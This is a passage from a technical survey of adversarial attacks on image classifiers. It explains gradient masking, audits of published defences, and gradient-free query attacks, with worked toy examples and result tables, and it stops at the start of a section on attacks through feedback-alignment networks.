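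Defense-GAN, by Samangouei and colleagues, illustrates gradient masking and its limits. The defender trains a generator G to turn a vector z into an image of a digit. To classify an image x, the defence searches for the z whose image G(z) is closest to x, then classifies G(z) instead of x. Athalye and colleagues therefore searched for a z whose image is close to x but misclassified. They found one for every image, with changes about 1.46 times as large as those needed to fool an undefended classifier.

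Defense-GAN's imperfect search undid the attack by altering the adversarial images, which a perfect search would have left unchanged. Athalye and colleagues then used BPDA instead and reduced the accuracy to 55%.

### The 2018 audit

Athalye and colleagues applied these methods to nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. They chose the papers that claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. Seven of the defences relied on masked gradients. The methods defeated six of those completely and the seventh, Defense-GAN, partially.

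| Defence | Type of masking | Accuracy in the original evaluation | Accuracy in the audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | shattered | 50% | 0% |
| Input transformations, such as JPEG compression | shattered | over 60% | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality, a detector of adversarial examples | shattered | – | 5% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | stochastic | 76.7%, at half the audit's budget | 0% (later corrected) |
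| Random resizing and padding | stochastic | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend | vanishing or exploding | 46% | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | vanishing or exploding | 70% or more | 55% |
| Adversarial training with PGD | none | 45.8% | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | none | 16% | 15% |

The rows are not comparable because the defences used different data and budgets. The two defences that held up both train on adversarial examples, and neither masks the gradient.

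Gradient masking can also make adversarial training less effective. Buckman and colleagues combined thermometer encoding with adversarial training and reported 80% robust accuracy. Athalye and colleagues reduced that to 30%, well below what adversarial training achieves alone. The network had trained only against a weak attack that worked poorly against the encoding, so it had not learned to resist a strong one.

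### Stochastic activation pruning

One of the seven defences is a form of pruning. *Stochastic Activation Pruning for Robust Adversarial Defense* (Dhillon, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2018) describes a method that randomly sets some activations, the numbers that one layer passes to the next, to zero each time the network classifies an image. The method doesn't permanently remove any weights. It needs no retraining, so a developer can add it to any trained network.

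In each layer, activation hⱼ gets a probability proportional to its size:

pⱼ = |hⱼ| / Σ|hₖ|

The method then draws r activations with these probabilities, allowing repeats. It zeroes every activation it did not draw and divides each of the others by its chance of being drawn at least once, qⱼ = 1 − (1 − pⱼ)ʳ.

For example, in a layer with activations 4, 3, 2 and 1 and four draws, the largest activation has p = 0.4 and survives 87% of the time. The smallest has p = 0.1 and survives 34% of the time. When it survives, dividing by 0.34 raises it from 1 to 2.9, so its average is still 0.34 × 2.9 ≈ 1. Each activation therefore keeps its usual value on average, and the network's output, averaged over many runs, is much the same as before.

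Dhillon and colleagues tested this on a CIFAR-10 network, making as many draws in each layer as it had activations. The attack in the table is an iterative version of FGSM that averaged ten gradients per step against the randomised network.

| Budget | Ordinary network | Randomised network, attacker uses its own gradient | Randomised network, attacker uses the ordinary network's gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
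| 0 | 89.8% | 83.3% | 83.3% |
| 1/255 | 66.3% | 82.0% | 75.2% |
| 2/255 | 50.1% | 80.2% | 67.0% |
| 4/255 | 31.0% | 76.7% | 50.8% |

At 4/255, the defence seems to raise accuracy from 31.0% to 76.7%. But the last column shows that an attacker who ignored the defence and attacked the original network did far better than one who attacked the defended network directly. Dhillon and colleagues noticed this and attributed it to the noise and computation involved in attacking a randomised network. That explanation is probably right, but it means that the 76.7% measured the difficulty of the attack and greatly overstated the network's robustness.

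In the 2018 audit, Athalye and colleagues applied EOT with ten gradients per step and reported 9% accuracy at a budget of 0.015 and 0% at 0.031. Dhillon and Carlini (2020), one researcher from each side, explained in *Erratum Concerning the Obfuscated Gradients Attack on Stochastic Activation Pruning* that the audit had attacked a faulty copy of the defence, one that did not average its output over many runs. To reach the published clean accuracy of about 83% without averaging, Carlini had doubled the number of draws, which weakens the defence because fewer activations drop out. In the four-activation example, doubling the draws to eight raises the smallest activation's chance of survival from 34% to 57%.

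The EOT attack mostly failed against the correct version. Even after more than 10,000 steps, the attacker could push fewer than half of the images to a chosen wrong class with a perturbation limit of 0.031. Dhillon and Carlini then looked for signs of masking by trying adversarial examples made on the original network, which succeeded 70% of the time. This led them to a version of BPDA that kept the random dropping on the forward pass but omitted it on the backward pass, so that every gradient came from the original network. This attack reduced accuracy to 0.1%.

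The audit was therefore right that the defence adds almost no robustness, but its evidence for this was wrong. A failed EOT attack also turned out not to prove robustness. Dhillon and Carlini also warn against using BPDA for every difficulty, because a wrong gradient often makes an attack less effective.

### Masking by accident

Gradient masking can be unintentional, and a common cause is training on FGSM examples. A network can lower its loss on these single-step examples either by becoming robust or by curving the loss surface around each training image so that following the gradient produces a harmless perturbation. Athalye and colleagues credit Tramèr and colleagues with showing that networks can learn to make the gradient point the wrong way. This would explain why the FGSM-trained networks of Mądry and colleagues failed against PGD at large perturbation budgets.

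Masking can also arise in later and stronger forms of training. Talluri's *AUTO-ART* (2026), a survey combined with a testing tool, describes 2025 work which found that TRADES, a popular variant of adversarial training, masks gradients with some batch sizes, learning rates and weightings of its loss.

Ordinary training can cause gradient masking. In *Busting the Paper Ballot*, Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers, without any defence, to decide whether a voter had filled in a bubble on a ballot paper. When they attacked one of these networks, a ResNet-20 trained on clearly blank or filled bubbles, the gradient was exactly zero at the first PGD step for all 1,000 images they tried.

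The gradient was zero because of rounding. For one image, the network's two scores were 49.2 for "marked" and −48.6 for "blank". The softmax function turns scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by their sum. The probability of "blank" should have been about 3 × 10⁻⁴³, but ordinary 32-bit numbers lose precision below about 10⁻³⁸, and the computer returned zero. The gradient of the usual loss with respect to the scores is the predicted probabilities minus the correct ones, so it was (1, 0) − (1, 0) = (0, 0), and backpropagation then returned zero for every pixel.

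Multiplying both weights of the two-weight classifier by 300 also masks its gradient. The score of (0.5, 0.4) becomes 120, while the decision boundary and all the adversarial examples stay where they were. But the probability of the wrong class and the gradient are now both too small to store as 32-bit floating-point numbers. Training that keeps raising a network's confidence can also mask the gradient without making the network any harder to fool.

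Mahmood and colleagues solved the problem by changing the loss. They used the difference between the two raw scores, which involves no exponentials, so its gradient doesn't vanish when the network is confident. The table compares the two losses for ResNet-20 networks with different training data. The attack is APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size.

| Budget | Clear bubbles only, usual loss | Clear bubbles only, score difference | Ambiguous marks included, usual loss | Ambiguous marks included, score difference |
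|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 100% | 100% | 16.8% | 0% |
| 8/255 | 100% | 100% | 30.4% | 0% |
| 16/255 | 100% | 99.5% | 64.7% | 0% |
| 32/255 | 100% | 92.1% | 64.7% | 0% |
| 64/255 | 100% | 50.0% | 64.5% | 0% |
| 255/255 | 100% | 0% | 64.4% | 0% |

All the apparent robustness of the network trained with ambiguous marks came from gradient masking. The other network also masked its gradient, since no classifier can be right 100% of the time when the attacker may replace the whole image. But it still classified every image correctly at 8/255 after Mahmood and colleagues repaired the attack. A masked gradient invalidates a test that relies on it, but doesn't show that the network is fragile.

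### Warning signs and their limits

Athalye and colleagues list five results that suggest a masked gradient:

- A single-step attack does better than an iterative one.
- A black-box attack does better than a white-box one, although the white-box attacker knows more.
- An attack with no limit on the change still fails on some images.
- Random sampling within the budget finds adversarial examples that the gradient-based attack missed.
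- A larger budget doesn't make the attack more successful.

Each sign of gradient masking is a contradiction between two test results, or between a test result and common sense. The ballot classifiers show two of these signs: their accuracy stayed high at an unlimited attack budget, and in one case it rose as the budget grew. Thermometer encoding with adversarial training had 80% accuracy under its own white-box attack but 67% against examples made on another model. Stochastic activation pruning showed the same sign in its original paper.

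Passing these checks is much weaker evidence than failing them. If every attack in an evaluation is weak in the same way, the results agree and show no sign of gradient masking. Random sampling is a particularly insensitive check because random noise rarely fools even networks that are very easy to attack, as Szegedy and colleagues showed on MNIST. Athalye and colleagues acknowledge that their list may not cover every case.

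### AutoAttack and adaptive attacks

Croce and Hein (2020) put together AutoAttack partly because so many published evaluations had failed through badly tuned attacks or masked gradients. Two of its four attacks are APGD with different losses. One uses the usual loss. The other uses the difference of logits ratio, where "logits" are the raw scores z:

DLR = −( score of the correct class − highest other score ) / ( highest score − third-highest score )

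The numerator avoids the rounding problem in the ballot classifiers. The denominator makes the loss independent of scale, so multiplying all the scores by 300 does not change it. The loss needs at least three classes, so Mahmood and colleagues dropped it. The third attack, FAB, searches for the smallest change that crosses the decision boundary. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradient, so it can expose masking that defeats the others.

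Talluri reports that Croce and Hein re-evaluated more than 50 defended models and found lower robust accuracy than originally reported in all but one case, often by more than ten percentage points. But a defence can still hinder all four of the attacks that make up AutoAttack. Talluri also describes an attack that outperformed AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defended models. It targets imbalanced gradients, where one part of the loss dominates the gradient and pulls the attack in a poor direction.

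Athalye and colleagues recommend testing a defence with adaptive attacks, which are designed after the defence is complete and with full knowledge of it. They also recommend counting an image as safe only if every attack fails on it. Suppose one attack fools a model on half the images and another fools it on the other half. The model's robust accuracy is 50% against each attack alone, but 0% against an attacker who can try both.

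### Diffusion models as a defence

The most instructive recent cases involve diffusion models, image generators that learn to remove noise. In diffusion-based purification, the defender adds random noise to an image to drown out any adversarial change. A diffusion model then removes the noise in many small steps, and an ordinary network classifies the result. *DiffAttack* (2023) attributes AutoAttack's failure against such defences to vanishing or exploding gradients, heavy memory use and randomness.

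Many evaluations avoided the long gradient computation by using BPDA and treating purification as if it left the image unchanged. This approximation was poor, and *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) found that attacks using the defence's real gradient were more successful. One purification method, DISCO, had 0% robust accuracy under such an attack. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) explains the difference by comparing how much each defence changes a clean image. The approximation holds for blurring and JPEG compression because they change the image little, but diffusion models alter its structure so much that the surrogate gradient no longer matches the defence. *Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2025) still uses the approximation because the full gradient takes too much time and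 memory.

*DiffBreak* (Kassis, Hengartner and Yu, 2024) found errors in every earlier implementation of the full gradient that it examined. To save memory, these programs store only the intermediate images and recompute the rest on the backward pass. In some, a rounding difference made the backward pass use slightly different time steps from the forward pass. Some attacks averaged too few random runs. Some defences also guide the purification by repeatedly comparing the emerging image with the original, but the programs ignored this effect of the input on the output.

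Kassis and colleagues first changed only the gradient and kept the usual test, which purifies the final image once. This lowered the robust accuracy of DiffPure, one of the original defences of this kind, from 62.11% to 48.05%. They then purified each image ten times, since an attacker can often submit the same image again. The next table gives results for DiffPure and a second defence, GDMP, on 256 CIFAR-10 images at a budget of 8/255.

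| Defence | Gradient used by the attacker | All ten copies classified correctly | Majority of ten copies classified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | no attack | 89.06% | 91.02% |
| DiffPure | BPDA | 32.81% | 72.27% |
| DiffPure | corrected full gradient | 17.19% | 39.45% |
| GDMP | no attack | 91.80% | 92.19% |
| GDMP | BPDA | 27.73% | 53.52% |
| GDMP | corrected full gradient | 7.03% | 16.80% |

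Requiring all ten copies to be right is a severe test, and the majority vote is fairer to a defender who can do ten runs. Under that vote, DiffPure keeps 39.45% accuracy, so some of its robustness was real.

The largest error concerned MimicDiffusion, which starts from pure noise and uses the input image only as guidance. The gradient through the guidance requires second derivatives, which standard software doesn't calculate unless the user asks for them, so the original evaluation had no meaningful gradient. With the correct gradient, robust accuracy fell from the published 92.67% to 25.78% under a majority vote of 128 copies, and to 2.73% if all 128 had to be classified correctly.

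Researchers disagree about how well averaging works against these defences. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *DiffHammer*, argue that averaging the gradient over all random runs misleads the attacker, and propose attacking selected vulnerable runs instead. Kassis and colleagues reply that plain averaging works once the gradients are computed correctly. In their tests, the selective attack did about as well as plain averaging against DiffPure but worse against GDMP, where majority-vote accuracy was 25.39% under the selective attack and 16.80% under plain averaging.

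Kassis and colleagues also built an attack that makes smooth changes across neighbouring pixels, which added noise does not easily drown out. It left DiffPure with at most 3.13% accuracy on CIFAR-10, even under majority vote. The attack limits how different the image looks but not the norm of the change, so it doesn't show that the 39.45% was due to gradient masking. *TARO* (2026) confirms that two older purification methods drop to 0.0% under this attack, and proposes a defence that holds up much better. The history of such claims is a reason to wait for other researchers to attack the new defence.

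A defence that survives attack may not be masking its gradient. *Keep It Real* (Räber, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) tested defences that compress and reconstruct an image before classifying it. One of its adaptive attacks trained a separate network to imitate the compression and used that network's gradient on the backward pass, which is a better surrogate than treating the compression as if it did nothing. Defences that produced realistic images still did best. For one method on ImageNet at a budget of 8/255, accuracy was 21.18% in the realistic setting and 8.60% in the less realistic one. Räber and colleagues conclude that masking doesn't explain the difference. They may be right, but their attacks used ten PGD steps by default, whereas Athalye and colleagues used between 100 and 10,000.

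### The extra cost to attackers

Masking does increase the computation that some attacks need. Dhillon and colleagues needed about 20 seconds on eight graphics processors to compute one gradient of their randomised network for 512 images. A single attack step took more than half an hour when it averaged 100 gradients, and about six hours when it averaged 1,000. An attacker who only has a standard FGSM or PGD program, or who must attack many images quickly, may give up.

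Athalye and colleagues argue that making an attack take ten seconds instead of one doesn't make a network robust, because the same adversarial examples still exist. Attacks also tend to need less computation over time. BPDA eventually defeated stochastic activation pruning with gradients from the original network, which take much less computation than averaging over the randomised one. Kassis and colleagues sped up the averaging by as much as 41 times and published their code. Some attackers need to do the computation only once. For example, the empty bubbles on a ballot are all meant to look the same, so a dishonest printer could reuse one adversarial bubble on every ballot.

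## Attacks that use no gradients

BPDA and the other methods for getting around masked gradients still need a gradient from some part of the defended model. An attacker who sees only the model's outputs cannot compute one, but can follow the gradient of a different network or search for adversarial inputs using the target's scores, or even just its labels. The argument for gradient-free training is based on the false assumption that such an attacker is helpless.

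### Transfer from a substitute network

In a transfer attack, the attacker can train a substitute network on the target's outputs, as in the attack on MetaMind, Amazon and Google, or skip the training and use another published network for the same task.

The attack can succeed even if the substitute is quite inaccurate. The two-weight target classifier has w = (2, −1.5) and misclassifies (0.35, 0.55), the input that FGSM returns for (0.5, 0.4) with ε = 0.15. A substitute with w = (1, −1) has a gradient with the same signs, so FGSM returns the same input. A substitute with w = (2, 0.5) has the wrong second sign, so FGSM returns (0.35, 0.25), which the target still puts in class A with a score of 0.325.

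Adversarial examples made on a substitute network often fool a separately trained target, probably because both networks learn the same fragile features. They transfer less well when the target was trained differently from the substitute, as Mądry and colleagues found when they attacked their adversarially trained network with examples made on a copy trained in the ordinary way.

A developer can also train a network specifically to resist transfer attacks. Tramèr and colleagues' ensemble adversarial training adds adversarial examples made on other networks to the training set. One ImageNet network trained this way misclassified 24.2% of clean images, and the strongest of several transfer attacks raised this to only 33.4%. Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly (2019), in *There are No Bit Parts for Sign Bits in Black-Box Attacks*, attacked the same network by querying it directly. Their attack raised the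 error rate to 40.6% after 20 queries per image and 90.75% after 1,000, so the network still had many adversarial examples that the transfer attacks had not found.

Some transfer tests overstate robustness because of a software default. Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, examined a defence that adds a stabilising layer to an adversarially trained network. The defence kept 60.9% accuracy on images that AutoAttack had generated against the original network, without the added layer. But AutoAttack returns the unmodified image when it finds no adversarial example, so most of the transferred images were clean. When the researchers instead transferred the images with the highest loss, whether or not they had fooled the original network, accuracy fell to 52.2%, slightly below the original network's 53.9%.

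### Estimating the gradient from scores

Many services return a score for each label as well as the label itself. An attacker can use these scores to measure how the loss responds to a small change in one pixel value:

∂L/∂xᵢ ≈ [ L(x + h·eᵢ) − L(x − h·eᵢ) ] / 2h

Here eᵢ is a change to pixel value i alone, and h is the step size. This central finite difference takes two queries per value. A 32 × 32 colour image has 3,072 values, so one gradient takes 6,144 queries. For an ImageNet network with colour inputs of 299 × 299 pixels, it takes 536,406.

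An estimated gradient can guide an attack better than the true one. The rippled score from earlier has a slope of −2 in the first input at (0.5, 0.4), although the underlying slope is +2. A finite difference with a step of h = 0.001 is small enough to follow the ripple and gives −1.97. A step of h = 0.1 spans the ripple and gives +1.82, which has the same sign as the underlying slope. The method fails on the sign-output classifier because small steps to either side of (0.5, 0.4) return the same output, so the estimated gradient is zero.

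Natural evolution strategies, or NES, need far fewer queries. The attacker changes all the pixels at once in a random direction u, measures the slope in that direction, and averages over several directions:

∂L/∂x ≈ average of [ ( L(x + σu) − L(x − σu) ) / 2σ ] · u

The two-weight classifier shows why this works. Its score has a slope of 0.5 in the direction (1, 1) and 3.5 in the direction (1, −1). Multiplying each slope by its direction gives (0.5, 0.5) and (3.5, −3.5), and their average is (2, −1.5), the exact gradient.

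The result is exact only because two directions cover two inputs. For a 32 × 32 colour image, 50 random directions take 100 queries and give a rough estimate. Its cosine similarity with the true gradient is about 0.13, where 1 is perfect alignment. For a single random direction, the similarity is typically 0.02. A 20-step attack therefore takes 2,000 queries with NES and 122,880 with central differences, though each NES step makes less progress.

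A rough estimate of the gradient is often good enough. Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly gave FGSM the correct sign for only the 30% of pixel values with the largest gradients and random signs for the rest. The attack still fooled ordinary networks on about 70% of images.

### SignHunter and the public challenges

Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly used this observation to design SignHunter, which looks only for the signs of the gradient. The attacker starts by randomly adding or subtracting ε at every pixel value, then flips all the signs. If the loss rises, the attacker keeps the flip, and otherwise reverses it. The attacker then does the same with the first half of the values, the second half, each quarter, and so on.

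On the two-weight classifier with ε = 0.15, suppose the attacker first raises both inputs, which gives a score of 0.475. Lowering both gives 0.325, so the attacker keeps that change. Raising only the first input again gives 0.925, which is worse, so the attacker reverses it. Raising only the second gives (0.35, 0.55) with a score of −0.125. The attacker has now found the same adversarial example as FGSM, using four queries.

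Mądry's group published challenges in which outsiders attacked adversarially trained networks whose weights were secret. The group had released the weights by the time Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly ran SignHunter, but SignHunter used only the networks' outputs, with up to 5,000 queries per image. The table gives the networks' accuracy under each attack as of February 2019, so a lower number means a stronger attack.

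| Attack | MNIST, budget 0.3 | CIFAR-10, budget 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Best transfer attack submitted | 92.76% | 63.39% |
| SignHunter | 91.47% | 47.16% |
| PGD with the weights | 89.71% | 45.71% |
| Best white-box attack | 88.56% | 44.71% |

Successful SignHunter attacks took 233 queries on average for MNIST and 569 for CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-10, SignHunter did almost as well as PGD without using the gradient, and much better than transfer attacks. Its main drawback was the computation it needed, since PGD used 200 gradient computations per image there. Both networks still resisted most attacks on MNIST and nearly half on CIFAR-10, so direct queries don't defeat every network, but they succeed nearly as often as white-box attacks, whether that rate is high or low.

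### Search without an estimated gradient

Some attackers don't estimate a gradient at all. GenAttack, which Alzantot, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *GenAttack*, introduced, is a genetic algorithm that pushes an image into a class of the attacker's choice:

1. The attacker makes several copies of the image, typically six, and adds different random noise to each, within the budget.
2. The attacker queries the target with every copy and ranks the copies by how strongly the target favours the chosen class over all the others.
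3. If the best copy already belongs to the chosen class, the attack has succeeded. Otherwise, the best copy goes into the next generation unchanged.
4. To fill the other places, the attacker repeatedly draws two parents, favouring high-ranked copies, and takes each pixel value from one parent or the other.
5. The attacker adds random changes to a few values, clips the result to the budget, and returns to step 2.

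The table compares GenAttack with ZOO, an earlier attack based on finite differences. Query counts are medians over successful attacks.

| Undefended network | ZOO, success | ZOO, queries | GenAttack, success | GenAttack, queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, budget 0.3 | 98% | 2,118,222 | 100% | 996 |
| CIFAR-10, budget 0.05 | 93.3% | 2,064,798 | 96.5% | 804 |
| ImageNet, budget 0.05 | 18% | 2,611,456 | 100% | 11,081 |

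ZOO is a weak baseline. An NES attack published at about the same time needed 14,737 queries on the same ImageNet network, so most of GenAttack's saving over ZOO came from not computing differences one pixel at a time. On ImageNet, GenAttack also searched for a coarse pattern of noise and enlarged it to fit the image. With neither this technique nor a gradually shrinking mutation rate, it needed 97,493 queries.

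GenAttack also worked against defences that shatter the gradient. On CIFAR-10 it succeeded on 93% of images when the defence reduced the number of brightness levels, with a median of 2,796 queries. Against JPEG compression it succeeded on 88%, but with three times the perturbation budget (0.15). A defence that randomly dropped half the pixels and reconstructed them took far more queries to attack, because Alzantot and colleagues averaged the results of 32 queries for each candidate. The attack succeeded on 70% of images with a median of about 188,000 queries, again at a budget of 0.15.

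Square attack is simpler and usually faster. The attacker picks a square patch at a random position, changes its colour within the budget, and queries the target. The attacker keeps the patch if it shrinks the correct class's lead over the next class, and otherwise discards it. Qin, Fan and colleagues (2021), in *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, ran it on undefended networks with a budget of 0.05 and a limit of 10,000 queries. It succeeded on 98% of CIFAR-10 images with an average of 137 queries, and on every ImageNet image with an average of 77. Square attack remains a standard test. *Random Logit Scaling* (2026) still divides score-based attacks into those that estimate a gradient and those that search at random.

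### Attacks that see only the label

If a service returns only the predicted label, score-based searches don't work, because most small changes to an image don't change the label. According to *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* (2025), the attacker has to search close to the decision boundary, where small changes can affect the label.

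Boundary Attack, by Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, starts from an image that the target already assigns to another class. The attacker makes small random moves that tend towards the original image, and keeps each one only if the target still gives a wrong label. The image gradually comes to look like the original while staying on the wrong side of the decision boundary. Alzantot and colleagues report that Boundary Attack needs about 72 times as many queries as GenAttack on an undefended ImageNet network.

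HopSkipJump, by Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, makes better use of each label by estimating the direction of the boundary. The sign-output classifier with w = (2, −1.5) is a good test because its gradient is zero and it outputs only the class. The attacker wants to change the class of (0.5, 0.4) and knows one input classified as B, (0.1, 0.9).

The attacker first bisects the line between the two points. The midpoint, (0.3, 0.65), is in class B, so the boundary lies between it and the original. The next midpoint, (0.4, 0.525), is in class A, so the boundary lies between the two midpoints. The fifth query, at roughly (0.388, 0.541), is in class B and differs from the original by at most 0.141 in either input, so it is already an adversarial example for ε = 0.15. Further halving locates the boundary near (0.397, 0.529), at an L2 distance of 0.165 from the original.

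The attacker then looks for a shorter route:

1. From the boundary point, the attacker takes tiny steps in several directions and records the label after each. With eight evenly spaced directions, four lead into class A and four into class B.
2. Adding up the class A directions and subtracting the class B directions gives an arrow proportional to (2.41, −1). The true gradient of the hidden score is (2, −1.5), so the estimate is off by about 14 degrees.
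3. The attacker moves 0.165 from the boundary point in the opposite direction, deeper into class B, and reaches (0.244, 0.592).
4. The attacker bisects again between this point and the original, and finds the boundary near (0.372, 0.496).

The new point is 0.160 from the original, which is the shortest possible distance to three decimal places. The attacker has recovered a usable direction from a classifier whose gradient is zero almost everywhere. With thousands of pixels and a curved boundary, the attacker needs many rounds and many more labels in each. RayS, a label-only attack from 2020, restricts the search to directions in which every pixel value changes by the same amount. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) adopts RayS's objective of finding the direction with the nearest boundary.

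### Why a failed search proves little

Every query attack has a limit on the number of queries and a limit on the size of the change to the input. *Dashed Line Defense* (2026) states the usual rule that an attack fails if it runs out of queries. A failure therefore means that one search method found no successful change within its query limit.

Success rates can differ widely between gradient-free methods. In *Black-box adversarial attacks using Evolution Strategies*, Qiu, Custode and Iacca (2021) tried to make a single undefended network assign ImageNet images to chosen classes, with 10,000 queries per image. A version of NES succeeded on 4.24% of the images, while CMA-ES, which uses each generation to learn which changes work well together, succeeded on 77.09%.

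Success rates can also mislead. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2019) report in *Evolution Attack On Neural Networks* that their attack always succeeds, but they ran it until it did. They penalized large changes but set no fixed limit on the size of the changes or the number of queries.

Randomness can also make query attacks fail. Qin and colleagues studied a defence that adds a little random noise to every image before classifying it (*On the Effectiveness of Small Input Noise*, 2021). A query attacker compares two outputs to decide whether a change helped, and the noise may affect the comparison more than the change does. The paper describes the resulting search as similar to random motion.

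Suppose the two-weight classifier adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 to each input. An attacker who compares the scores after steps of 0.001 forwards and backwards in the direction (1, −1) expects them to differ by 0.007. The noise in that difference has a standard deviation of 0.071, so the attacker gets the sign right only 54% of the time. With steps of 0.1, the expected difference is 0.7 and the noise hardly matters, although the classifier's decision boundary is the same.

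Larger steps are less reliable on a real network because its loss is curved. Qin and colleagues found that NES failed on 5.1% of ImageNet images with a step of 0.01 and on 22.8% with a step of 0.05. The attacker can also average several queries per image, which is EOT without gradients. On one CIFAR-10 network with the noise defence, averaging ten queries reduced Square attack's failure rate from 30.1% to 12.1%, with both rates measured within a limit of 10,000 queries. It reduced NES's failure rate only from 48.4% to 44.3%, because averaging left fewer queries for additional steps. *Understanding the Robustness of Randomized Feature Defense Against Query-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2023) likewise found that averaging weakened a defence that randomises a network's internal features but did not eliminate its benefit.

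Qin and colleagues then tuned the step size and the averaging for each attack. The table shows how often the attacks failed on a larger CIFAR-10 network, with a budget of 0.05 and at most 10,000 queries.

| Defence | NES | SignHunter | Square attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 3% | 2% |
| Random noise | 5.0% | 22.6% | 11.6% |
| Adversarial training | 80.7% | 47.6% | 49.9% |
| Adversarial training and random noise | 84.2% | 73.7% | 73.0% |

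Noise alone did little once the attacker adapted, but combining it with adversarial training added about 23 percentage points against Square attack. That gain is useful to a company whose customers can only send queries, but it would not help if the weights leaked. Qin and colleagues did not test transfer attacks. Failure rates also depended heavily on the attack. Against the adversarially trained network, NES failed on four images in five, while SignHunter failed on fewer than half.

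### The anti-adversary layer

*Combating Adversaries with Anti-adversaries* (Alfarra, Pérez and colleagues, 2022) proposed a defence that misleads score-based searches without randomness. The defence first finds the label that the network would give an image. It then shifts the image by two gradient steps that make the network more confident in that label, and classifies the shifted image.

In the reported results, the layer raised an undefended CIFAR-10 network's accuracy under a 10,000-query NES attack from 4.8% to 72.7%. On an adversarially trained network, it raised accuracy from 66.2% to 80.7% under Square attack and from 60.5% to 79.2% under AutoAttack.

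Croce and colleagues pointed out that making a network more confident in its answer does not change the answer. On the two-weight classifier, two steps of 0.15 per input would add 1.05 to every positive score and subtract 1.05 from every negative one, so the decision boundary and all the adversarial examples would stay where they were. On a real network, the layer makes the confidence so high almost everywhere that the loss becomes nearly flat. This hinders both PGD and Square attack, which uses no gradient but relies on changes in the scores.

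RayS uses only the predicted label, not the scores. Croce and colleagues ran it with 10,000 queries per image on the adversarially trained network and measured 66.6% accuracy both with and without the layer. Transferring adversarial examples from the unprotected network lowered both figures to 63.7%. Alfarra and colleagues had also tried label-only attacks and measured 86.0% with and without the layer. That was only 2 points below the network's 88.0% accuracy on clean images, so Croce and colleagues suspected that the attack had been set up wrongly or stopped too early.

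Alfarra and colleagues acknowledged that any example that fools the original network also fools the defended one. They considered it unrealistic for an attacker to exploit this, because doing so requires knowledge of the network's internals, and argued that resistance to attackers without that knowledge has practical value of its own. But RayS doesn't need that knowledge and uses less information about the network than NES or Square attack does, and the layer had no effect on it.

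## Networks trained with inexact gradients

Some training methods fall between ordinary and gradient-free training. They still use the loss to decide how to change each weight, but replace part of the gradient calculation with random numbers or a more convenient formula. Several researchers have reported that networks trained this way are much harder to fool. In the best-known test, however, the attacker used the same inexact calculation and so followed the wrong gradient.

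### Feedback alignment

Backpropagation computes an error signal δ for each layer, starting at the output. Suppose layer l receives the numbers hₗ₋₁ from the layer below, multiplies them by its weight matrix Wₗ to get aₗ, and applies a nonlinear function φ. The error signal and the weight update are

δₗ = ( Wₗ₊₁ᵀ δₗ₊₁ ) ⊙ φ′(aₗ)

ΔWₗ = −η δₗ hₗ₋₁ᵀ

Here ᵀ swaps rows and columns, ⊙ multiplies entry by entry, and η is a small step size. The backward pass uses the same weights as the forward pass, in the opposite direction.

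Neuroscientists doubt that the brain works like this, because signals cross a synapse in one direction and no known mechanism would keep a separate set of return connections equal to the forward ones. This is called the weight transport problem. Lillicrap and colleagues avoided it with feedback alignment, which replaces the transposed weights with a matrix B that the developer draws at random and never changes:

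δₗ = ( Bₗ₊₁ δₗ₊₁ ) ⊙ φ′(aₗ)

The formula for ΔWₗ stays the same. Training still works on simple tasks because the forward weights gradually come to resemble B, which makes the error signal roughly right.

Adding a hidden layer to the two-weight classifier shows the difference between backpropagation and feedback alignment. Each input passes through a hidden unit that leaves positive numbers unchanged, and the output weights are still (2, −1.5). For the class A input (0.5, 0.4), the loss has a slope of about −0.40 with respect to the score. Backpropagation gives the hidden units the error signal −0.40 × (2, −1.5) = (−0.80, 0.60). Feedback alignment replaces the output weights in this calculation with B = (0.8, 0.5), which gives (−0.32, −0.20). The second unit's signal has the wrong sign, but the two error signals are 69 degrees apart. A small enough step lowers the loss whenever the angle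 is below 90 degrees, so training can still make progress.

The angle is often larger in real networks. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks without Weight Transport* (Akrout, 2019) cites measurements of more than 80 degrees in most layers of two large image networks. *Overcoming Rank Collapse in Feedback Alignment* (Boeshertz, Pascanu and Clopath, 2026) reports that the upper layers of a small CIFAR-10 network aligned with their feedback matrices, but the lower layers did not. *Random Feedback Alignment Algorithms to train Neural Networks* (Chu and Bacho, 2023) reports that networks can align closely and still perform poorly.

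Direct feedback alignment sends the output layer's error straight to every other layer, each with its own random matrix:

δₗ = ( Bₗ δ_out ) ⊙ φ′(aₗ)

Sign-symmetry rules use more information about the weights. They keep the sign of each forward weight and discard its size:

- Uniform: B = sign(Wᵀ).
- Fixed random magnitude: B = M ⊙ sign(Wᵀ), where M holds positive random numbers that the developer draws once.
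- Batchwise random magnitude: the same formula, but the developer redraws M after every update.

None of these rules is gradient-free. They all differentiate the loss at the output, use the derivative φ′ in every layer, and give the last layer its exact gradient. Boeshertz and colleagues point out that the signal in the lower layers is not strictly a gradient of the loss, but it comes from the same calculations with one matrix replaced.

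The trained network computes its scores from W alone, without using B, so an attacker who knows W can compute the network's input gradient by standard backpropagation.

### An attack through the wrong matrix

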